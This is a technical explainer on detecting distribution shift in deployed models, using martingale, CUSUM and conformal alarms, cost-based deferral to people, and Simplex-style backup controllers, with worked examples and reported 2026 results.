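A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were 2% and the gambler stopped on reaching 100, average wealth would be at least 0.02 × 100 = 2, but fair bets can't raise the average above 1. To cap the lifetime false-alarm probability at 1%, the operator sets α = 0.01 and raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

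In the CUSUM example, ln 100 is the same level on a logarithmic scale, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. CUSUM's floor at zero is equivalent to topping up the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Because the top-ups are unlimited, the gambler is certain to reach 100 eventually.

But a gambler without top-ups can lose nearly everything before the change. In the example, 1,000 ordinary outcomes lower the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by about 51 on average. After the change, the gambler has to recover that loss and gain another 4.6 to raise the alarm, which takes about 790 outcomes instead of 66.

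### Conformal p-values as the source of bets

Unlike the bets above, a conformal p-value requires neither correct answers nor a known error rate. The monitor computes a score for each new case, such as the entropy of the prediction, and ranks it among the scores seen so far. The p-value is the fraction of those earlier scores that are lower, with ties broken at random. As in split conformal prediction, every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

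Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, describe a common bet, which multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \eta\,(p - 0.5)$$

The gambler chooses η, between −2 and 2, before seeing p. With η = 1, p-values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.95 multiply the wealth by 1.4, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.45, for a combined factor of 2.11. If every p-value were 0.8 and η stayed at 1, the wealth would pass 100 after 18 bets. In practice, software adjusts η based on the earlier p-values.

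The weakness is that scores from after the change also join the pool. Suppose the pool holds 300 ordinary scores and every later score is higher than all of them. The first new score gets a p-value near 1. Once 300 new scores have joined, the next one is higher than all the old scores but only about half of the new ones, so its p-value is about 0.75. After 900 new scores, the p-value is about 0.63. As the changed data begin to look normal, a gambler who has not yet won may never win.

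### Repairs published in 2026

The obvious repair is to compare every new score with a fixed set of reference scores. Used naively, it causes false alarms. If the reference scores happen to be a little low, new scores rank at perhaps 0.53 on average forever, and a gambler who notices can win without any change. In February 2026, Shaer and colleagues corrected for this by charging a fee on every bet:

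$$1 + \eta\,(p - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here n is the number of reference scores and δ is the accepted chance that they are unrepresentative enough to make the fee too small. With δ = 10%, the fee is 0.039 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.27 for 20. With 20, the p-values must average more than 0.77 before the gambler can profit. Shaer and colleagues found that the method outperformed the growing pool when there were about 500 or more reference scores.

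The two error levels combine, so with α = 5% and δ = 10%, the guaranteed limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability is 14.5%, although the measured rates were below 5%. An operator who wants a total of 1% could set both to 0.5%. This raises the wealth needed for an alarm to 200 and the fee with 1,000 scores to 0.055.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, removed the fee in September by calculating exactly where the next score should rank. Four reference scores divide the scale into five slots, and the first new score has a 1/5 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top slot, that slot is probably wide, so the next score has a 2/6 chance of landing there and a 1/6 chance for each of the others. In general, if $N_j$ of the t − 1 earlier scores landed in slot j, the chance for the next one is

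$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

Bets that are fair under these chances keep the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below α, without an added δ. But like the coverage guarantee, this limit holds only on average over reference sets. The signal also weakens, because each score in the top slot makes the next one there less surprising.

Kuang and Xia tested this on images with severe artificial damage from the first image onward. The table gives the number of images until 80% of runs had raised an alarm.

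| Clean reference images | Growing pool | Fixed set with fee | Exact rank prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | Not within 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, exact rank prediction needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than the fixed set with a fee. Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on detection that holds however long monitoring continues. With 20 reference scores, a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms and a shift of half a standard deviation, no method that works for every distribution can detect the change more than 72% of the time.

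A bet on the average p-value also misses changes in spread, because the average stays at 0.5 if a system's scores become more extreme in both directions. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, such bets had almost never detected this change after 1,000 observations, while a bet on the p-value's distance from 0.5 nearly always had. Splitting the starting wealth between the two bets detects both kinds of change with little extra delay.

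None of these steps stops the gambler from losing money before a late change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example with a growing pool in which the delay almost always exceeds 9% of the time before the change. If the change comes after 100,000 ordinary cases, that is a delay of more than 9,000 cases. Their fix, also from September, starts a new gambler at every case with a small share of the starting wealth, so a gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. Ville's inequality still applies if the shares add up to at most 1. If every gambler gets a full unit, the method controls the ARL instead.

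In October, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) combined restarts with a fixed reference set and the fee. The gambler who starts after 4,000 ordinary cases gets about 2.5 millionths of the wealth, which raises the logarithm of the required winnings by 12.9. Starting after 40,000 cases raises it by only another 2.8. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Liu and colleagues prove that no detector with a lifetime limit can avoid growth of that order.

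In their simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier fixed-set method took a median of 24 cases to detect an immediate change, but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 ordinary cases. The October method caught 90% of those late changes within 72 cases, while the earlier method needed 245. When damaged photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 photographs for the October method and 245 for the earlier one.

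| Method | Limit on lifetime false alarms | Growth of delay when the change comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Growing pool | α | Can be proportional to the time before the change |
| Fixed set with fee | α, except for a share δ of reference sets | Roughly proportional in tests |
| Exact rank prediction | α, averaged over reference sets | At most about the square root |
| Restarts, growing pool | α, or an ARL instead | Logarithmic |
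| Restarts, fixed set with fee | α, except for a share δ of reference sets | Logarithmic |

Kuang and Xia compared their method with the February one, as did Liu and colleagues, but neither group compared its method with the other's. Exact rank prediction looks better for a new system with few reference cases, and restarts look better for a system that will run for years. But the October method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so a busy system would have to monitor a sample or daily summaries.

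Like the label-free signals in the previous section, these tests can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas found that only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected a change that cut accuracy by more than ten points. Prinster, Han and colleagues try to solve this in *WATCH* (2025) by adapting the martingale to mild changes in the inputs, so that it responds mainly to harmful ones. When correct answers are available, CUSUM on the error rate avoids the problem.

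### Tests on safety classifiers

Leong also tested alarms on the four classifiers of harmful prompts used in the earlier tests of weighted conformal prediction. The main detector computed the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores and that of a fixed reference. Leong set each alarm threshold using 50 streams with no change, then ran 800 streams in which the prompts changed after the first 500.

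The alarm went off in all 800 streams, but in 68 it went off before the change, and in 45 it also went off in a matching stream with no change. Excluding both groups, which overlap, leaves 694 valid detections, or 87%. With a window of 100, the average delay was 40 prompts. False-alarm rates on unchanged streams of 500 prompts ranged from 2% to 9.5%. As in Leong's earlier tests, the new prompts differed in harmfulness as well as wording, so the results show how well the alarm detects a large artificial change, not how well it detects falling accuracy.

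Leong also tried a martingale with 50 gamblers running at once. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams without separate tuning for each classifier, but it was less sensitive for some classifiers. When changed prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic, it detected 13% of cases for the classifier Llama Guard, compared with 97% for the KS detector.

The martingale's false-alarm rate was low when measured, but Leong says it has no lifetime guarantee. Proving one would require bets that stay fair when the same frozen reference is used repeatedly, the problem that Shaer and colleagues' fee addresses. The error calculation covers only 50 starting points, while the streams ran for much longer. The unchanged streams were also drawn from the same 500 scores as the reference, which makes false alarms less likely than they would be with fresh prompts.

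CUSUM did well on small, persistent changes. In a simulation where 12% of prompts had changed, it detected every case, after an average of 88 prompts, while the KS detector caught 55% of cases and took an average of 1,421 prompts. CUSUM could also detect a change in 4% of prompts, after about 930 prompts. But the simulation used artificial scores and gave each detector the starting point of the change.

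Ordinary variety in the traffic was a bigger problem. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run gave false alarms in every stream and another showed almost no increase, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. An operator should therefore set the threshold on several weeks of real traffic, including weekends and any other regular variation, before relying on a calculated false-alarm rate.

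### Choosing the threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm builds up before the alarm sounds and how much a false alarm costs. Suppose the system in the CUSUM example makes 2,000 decisions a day, people check 100 of them, and each error costs £20. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% then costs an extra £2 per decision. Since people check one decision in 20, this is £40 for each outcome checked before the alarm sounds. Suppose also that a false alarm costs £5,000 in investigation and lost work, and that a real change of this size happens once a year.

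| Threshold | False alarms a year, at most | Their cost | Harm during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 20 | £98,090 | £2,620 | £100,710 |
| ln 1,000 | 1.9 | £9,330 | £3,930 | £13,260 |
| ln 10,000 | 0.19 | £930 | £5,240 | £6,170 |
| ln 100,000 | 0.02 | £90 | £6,560 | £6,650 |

Each step down the table removes 90% of the false alarms but adds 33 outcomes to the delay, and that extra delay costs about £1,310 per real change. The operator should keep raising the threshold as long as each step saves more than it costs, which here means stopping at ln 10,000. If a false alarm cost only £50, for someone to look at a chart, ln 100 would be the cheapest of the four thresholds, even with up to 20 false alarms a year. It would also be the cheapest if false alarms still cost £5,000 but each error cost £2,000.

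The right kind of limit also depends on what the alarm triggers. An ARL suits an alarm that prompts someone to look at recent cases, because an occasional mistake is tolerable and the worst-case delay does not grow as the system ages. A lifetime limit is better when the alarm triggers something expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product. One system can use both, with a CUSUM alarm prompting an inspection and a test martingale alarm required before anyone takes the drastic step.

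When no threshold is acceptable, the operator can check more decisions. In the example, checking 200 a day instead of 100 halves the harm done during the delay at any given threshold. It also doubles the false alarms per year, but raising the threshold by ln 2 reverses that increase and lengthens the delay by only ten outcomes.

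## Deciding which cases the system should pass on

An alarm is based on a run of cases, but the system must decide on each case as it arrives whether to act or pass it to a person. The usual rule compares the expected costs of the two choices. This works well while the stated confidence is roughly right, but when the confidence is far off, the rule can lose more money than having no system at all.

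### The cost rule

Suppose a handover to a person costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic decision costs 4. If the system is right with probability p, acting costs 4 × (1 − p) on average. That is 0.4 at p = 0.9, so acting is cheaper, and 1.6 at p = 0.6, so a handover is cheaper. The two costs are equal at p = 0.75. In general, the system should act when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{handover}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

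This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best way to trade errors against rejected cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. If the threshold is 75%, stating 95% when the correct figure is 85% doesn't change the decision.

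Selective prediction means answering some cases and declining others. An operator who can't quantify the harm from errors can set a maximum error rate for the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as quantifying the harm does, which is to answer a case when its expected loss is below a threshold.

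The operator can also use the costs to work out how high an error rate to tolerate. If an error costs as much as four handovers, the break-even error rate is 25%, and passing on a group of cases with a higher rate costs less than keeping it. The 5% limit in the release procedure would be the break-even rate if an error cost as much as 20 handovers. The break-even rate applies to the least confident cases the system keeps, so the average error rate over all kept cases should be lower.

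### How the rule fails

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) stress that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, which helps when a classifier is regularly overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. On optical and radar images of English farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds using the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

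A small, steady bias does not do much harm. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that it moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If the threshold is 75% and every confidence is 10 points too high, the system acts on some cases where it is right only 65% of the time. The average loss on those cases is 1.4 instead of 1.

A collapse costs far more. If stated confidence is 95% but true accuracy is 55%, the expected cost of an automatic decision under the rule is 0.2. The actual average cost is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, compared with 1 for passing the case on, yet the system still decides automatically. Here are the costs for the two weeks in the opening example, where a threshold of 75% keeps the same cases as the original 90%.

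| | Ordinary week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided automatically | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Wrong decisions | 120 | 855 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | 480 | 3,420 |
| Cost of handovers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,480 | 3,520 |
| Cost of passing on all 2,000 cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the bad week, the company would have been better off without the system. With a threshold of 96%, the system would have passed on every case that week, but also on every case in the ordinary week, when its confidence never exceeded 90%. A confidence threshold can handle ordinary uncertainty, but it can't detect a collapse by itself, because the collapse makes the confidence scores unreliable.

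### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

The operator needs a threshold that determines whether the system passes on each case, and a separate monitor that can suspend the threshold. The operator should set the threshold using labelled cases, since the system's stated confidence may be on the wrong scale even in normal use.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how many labelled cases are needed to check that a threshold keeps the error rate below a target. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. A threshold passes if that limit is below the target. For a target of 5% at 95% confidence, one threshold chosen in advance needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and correcting for the greater chance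 that one would pass by luck raises that minimum to 171.

With 1,000 labelled images, the best threshold let the classifier answer 85% of the test images with a 2% error rate, compared with 7% when it answered all of them. With 250 labelled images, no threshold could be certified for some of the scores. The guarantee from a certified threshold, like the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, no longer holds when the distribution shifts.

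The labelled cases also have to go through the whole system. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) used one model to score another model's answers. Of the answers scored at 80–90% confidence, 92% were right. When the system generated 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, only 78% of the kept answers in that confidence range were right. Picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. With 16 answers per question and a 5% error target, thresholds certified on individual answers missed the target in 44 of 67 model pairings, while thresholds certified on the selected answers missed it in none.

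### A monitor that can suspend the threshold

The monitor needs evidence other than the current case's confidence, such as a labelled sample or the mix of predicted classes. While the monitor suspends the threshold, the system passes on every case, or every case of the affected kind.

The cost rule also indicates when to suspend. With the same costs, passing everything on is cheaper once the estimated accuracy of the kept cases drops below 75%. Suppose the stated confidence is 95% and the operator suspects that accuracy has fallen to 55%. Suspending saves 0.8 per case if the suspicion is right and wastes 0.8 if it is wrong, so it pays as soon as a collapse is more likely than not. A system whose errors cost 20 handovers should be suspended on much weaker evidence. (This assumes enough staff to take the cases, which a later section covers.)

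*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version for language models that choose among fixed options. Each case gets a risk score, and the model answers only if the score is below a certified threshold. Three detectors monitor the decisions, and after an alarm every case has to meet a stricter threshold. With a target error rate of 10%, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under distribution shift when the risk score was learned, and in 5 to 15 when the score was based on the model's highest probability, with the same certification.

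Setting the threshold by how unfamiliar each input looked made little difference. Monitoring the mix of predicted labels was more useful, detecting 95–99% of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence and embeddings had missed. An alarm raises the threshold, but the threshold still applies to a score from the same model. In the bad week, raising it from 75% to 90% would have stopped nothing, so the monitor must be able to override the score entirely.

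### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every handover as equally good, but people make mistakes too. If the person is right with probability h, a handover costs the staff time plus the expected cost of the person's errors, and the system should act when

$$p > h - \frac{c_{\text{handover}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

With the same costs, the threshold is 75% if staff are always right and 65% if they are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, passing a case on costs 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, which is more than the 1.8 it would cost to let even the collapsed system decide.

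Learning to defer estimates h separately for each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the standard method. The classifier gets an extra output for "ask the person", and the training data include the person's answers as well as the correct ones. Training raises the output for the correct class in every example, and the extra output only in examples the person got right. Once trained, the system passes a case on when the extra output is the largest. It can then pass on a case where it is 80% confident if the person is usually right about such cases, and keep one at 60% if the person is usually wrong. The basic version counts only errors, so it needs an added penalty for staff time.

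A system that passes cases to a person relies on estimates of how accurate the model and the person are, and both can go out of date. According to *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), if the person's performance no longer matches the estimate, the system passes on cases that the model would handle better and keeps cases that the person would handle better. A person's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning.

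Mou and colleagues gave the deferral rule information about the time and the person's recent results. They tested it on small photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For the annotator with the largest gain, the combined accuracy of person and model rose from 90.4% to about 93.8%. Most of the gain came from learning the annotator's usual pattern, and withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from that pattern. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it passes on, so if it stops passing cases to a tired person, it can't detect when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check.

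If the mix of cases changes only because familiar kinds become more or less common, the rule still makes the right choice for each case, though the number of handovers may change a lot. If new kinds of case appear, the training data don't support the estimate for either the model or the person. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists distribution shift among the situations in which passing cases on by confidence can fail, even when the second decision-maker is an expert.

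*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) adds a detector that sends unfamiliar cases to the person before they reach the learned rule. It also recommends adjusting the detector as results come in, because the model may still do better than the person on cases that are only slightly unfamiliar.

### When language models decide whether to ask

Language model agents often decide for themselves which cases to pass on, with no explicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models from four families make this decision. The main tasks were predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, all with recorded human decisions to compare against. They used driving dilemmas as an extra check.

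Each model received a case and a statement of how accurate a simple rule was for such cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%.

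| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not been told the costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have shifted its threshold by 38 points, even if it changed no settings. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious than its smaller counterpart.

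The models' estimates of their own accuracy were a separate problem. The researchers inferred these estimates by removing the accuracy statement and finding which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model's own estimate affects escalation in the same way as a stated accuracy, so the exact size of these errors is uncertain.

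The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They measured how often each model followed that threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

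That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt stated the accuracy, which is the hardest part of the problem. Without that statement, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. Its score fell to about 84% over all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. In a real system, the stated accuracy would come from past data, so after a collapse, a model trained this way would apply the cost rule correctly to an outdated figure.

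### Blending in a cautious prediction

Suspending the threshold is abrupt, and some systems have to produce a prediction for every case. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, replace the hard switch with a gradual one. The method blends the model's prediction with a fallback distribution, a default prediction that the developer chooses in advance:

$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - T(x)\bigr)\,p_{\text{fallback}}(y \mid x)$$

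The weight T depends on the distance between the input's embedding and the training data. It can only fall as the distance grows, and it approaches zero for extremely unfamiliar inputs. A small network learns from ordinary validation data, without any unfamiliar examples, how fast T should fall. This works because some ordinary cases are further from the training data than others. Removing the most distant ones usually made the method clearly worse.

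Suppose a model predicts 90 with a standard deviation of 5, and the fallback is 50 with a standard deviation of 20.

| Weight on the model | Blended prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 23 |
| 0 | 50 | 20 |

The stated uncertainty nearly triples when trust first drops slightly, because the two predictions are far apart. It is greatest at intermediate levels of trust, where either prediction could be right.

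For numerical predictions, Ziomek and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives little probability to what actually happens. On artificially damaged face photographs, TrustMix reduced it from the original model's 8.36 to 1.57, while a simpler method that widens the uncertainty with distance reduced it to 2.12. The two methods were nearly equal on product and restaurant reviews from new websites. In image classification, TrustMix had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on heavily damaged images. On a collection with 100 classes, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.29 to 0.19, which is still too high for a threshold to work as intended.

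### What the blend depends on

The fallback determines the predictions far from the training data. By default, TrustMix uses the average and spread of the model's own predictions on the training set. In a simulation where the true values became less variable further from the training data, this default scored 0.71 (lower is better), compared with 0.66 for a fallback that used the true distribution and 11.29 for the original model. The default was good enough there, but the true values still centred on the same average. If they had moved to a new level, the blend would have pulled predictions back towards the old one.

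A poor fallback can also stop the threshold from catching unfamiliar cases. Suppose a two-class model is 95% confident, the threshold is 75%, and the system blends the model's probabilities directly with the fallback's. (TrustMix blends the logits, so its exact figures would differ.) With a 50/50 fallback, confidence drops below the threshold once the model's weight is under 0.56, and the case goes to a person. But if the fallback reflects the usual mix of cases, and 80% of those are in the class the model has predicted, confidence never drops below 80%. The system would then act on every unfamiliar case of that kind by guessing the more common class.

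The distance also has to rise when the model is failing. Its rank correlation with the model's errors was positive in all nine settings tested, but ranged from 0.08 on ship engine data to 0.49 on the face photographs. Cloud hardly changed the embeddings from the satellite encoders described earlier, so the weight might have stayed near 1 on those images. TrustMix can make a collapse less likely, but it still needs a separate monitor.

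### Auditing both sides of the threshold

People should check the rule in operation by auditing a random sample of both the cases the system kept and those it passed on. Auditing the kept cases shows how many errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the system stores the answer it would have given on each case it passed on, the audit also shows how much unnecessary work it is creating for staff. A second person should recheck some of the staff's decisions, because the right threshold depends on how often staff are right.

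A collapse can affect any level of confidence, so part of the audit should sample all the cases the system decides itself at the same rate. The rest should concentrate on cases near the threshold, where a small adjustment changes whether the system acts. Suppose the threshold is 75%, a wrong decision costs 4 and passing a case on costs 1. If only 60 of 100 audited cases between 75% and 80% were right, acting on them cost an average of 1.6 each, so the threshold should rise. If the system's unused answers were right in 90 of 100 cases between 70% and 75%, acting on them would have cost an average of only 0.4 each, so the threshold should come down.

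The audit should continue while the monitor has suspended the threshold. The system can keep recording the answers it would have given, and comparing them with staff decisions on the same cases shows whether its accuracy has recovered. In a random sample of 50 cases that would have cleared the threshold, seven errors or fewer would be good evidence that accuracy is above 75% again.

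## Switching to a backup controller or a safe state

Passing a case to a person works only if the case can wait. A car approaching an obstacle has a few seconds at most, so if its main software becomes unreliable, a backup on board has to take over. The backup can use a simpler controller to keep the car moving, or bring it to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside.

### The Simplex architecture

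The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a capable main controller that is too complex to verify, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a switch that selects between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the backup while gaining the features of the main controller.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program with a time limit, allow it to rearrange the items but not alter them, and check that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the final list is always correct.

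A command to a vehicle is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering angle is correct. The switch instead predicts where the command would take the vehicle, and allows the command if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there. The states from which the backup can do this form the recoverable region, and the switch has to act before the vehicle leaves it. Engineers can sometimes prove where the region ends. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions that prove a system will stay out of unsafe states.

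This check does not use the main controller's confidence, so the switch blocks a dangerous command even if the main controller assigns it 99% confidence.

The backup doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

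Sha lists three properties for engineers to verify: faults in the main software cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, the backup always runs on time, and the backup works despite every fault the design allows for. Hitomi's safe mode lacked the third property because its thruster settings were wrong.

### When the switch has to act

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can only brake. Braking starts 0.5 seconds after the switch acts and slows the car by 5 m/s every second. The car then needs

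$$0.5 \times 15 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 \text{ m}$$

The recoverable region is every combination of speed v and distance d where d is at least 0.5v + v²/10. The minimum distance is 15 m at 10 m/s and 105 m at 30 m/s. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration, the minimum at 15 m/s rises from 30 m to 52.5 m, so a region calculated for dry roads would be too large in the rain.

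The car also has to measure the distance, and the measurement has an error. Suppose the engineers add a margin of 6 m, so that the switch acts at a measured 36 m. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, the margin is three standard deviations, and the car is really closer than 30 m in only about 0.1% of approaches. If the true standard deviation is 10 m, the margin fails about 27% of the time. A car that starts braking 4 m too late hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. (This assumes that one error lasts for the whole approach, as with a misaligned sensor. If the error varied between readings, one of them would usually trigger the switch earlier.)

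If the error is 10 m, keeping the failure rate at 0.1% requires a margin of 30 m, so the switch would have to act at 60 m. Engineers can allow for this if they know about the error. But in a confidence collapse, the perception software may still report an error of 2 m, and a switch that sets its margin from that figure will brake too late.

The switch therefore needs a confidence estimate that does not share the main system's faults. This estimate could come from a separate sensor, a simple algorithm with known limits, or the worst error engineers measured in tests.

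### What the switch can share with the main system

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines how strict this separation has to be. It starts from an earlier design in which a geometric method uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to check a car's learned obstacle detector. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 m for b, an obstacle 30 m away would have to be at least 0.5 m high. The detection range limits how fast the car can safely drive.

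In a driving simulator, the researchers imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a separate safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer also uses learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

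The separate safety layer prevented every collision but usually stopped the car for an obstacle that wasn't in its way. Telling the safety layer where the lanes were removed most of those stops. When an obstacle did block the lane, both designs with a safety layer stopped the car, and it never finished the route. In another simulator, the safety layer could send the obstacle's position back to the planning software, and the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

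Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer must not use any output that the function it checks depends on, since one fault could then cause errors in both. Their definition allows the safety layer to use lane detection when checking obstacle detection, because neither uses the other's output.

However, the proof applies only when lane detection is working. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, and in a single large network they may also share layers, so heavy rain or smoke could disrupt both at once. The paper's formulas can be used to estimate the chance of an accident when both fail. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and the lane fault misleads the safety layer half of the time. The chance of an accident is then 10% with a fully separate safety layer, about 50% with shared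 lane detection and 91% with no safety layer. The tests were also limited to stationary obstacles and working sensors.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance because the protection works during flight instead of relying on proof beforehand that every component is correct. The main standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM first approved it in 2017 and lists the 2021 version as active. It was written with drones in mind but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

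The standard surrounds an unverified function, such as a machine-learning autopilot, with four assured components:

- **The input manager** checks incoming data, for example by testing whether independent measurements fit a known model of the aircraft's motion. The other components may not use unassured data directly.
- **The safety monitor** watches the unverified function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
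- **The recovery function** keeps the aircraft in a safe state. A person can fill this role.
- **The switch** passes on commands from whichever source the monitor selects.

The standard also separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor starts the recovery. In the braking example, the limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is a measured distance of 36 m. Crossing the limit means that the whole arrangement has failed. The arrangement protects only against problems that the monitor can detect and the recovery function can handle.

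Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets is an established example. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns. The system monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot is the unverified component, and the system intervenes regardless of how confident the pilot feels.

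Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler form of intervention on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{pilot} + \lambda \times \text{backup}$$

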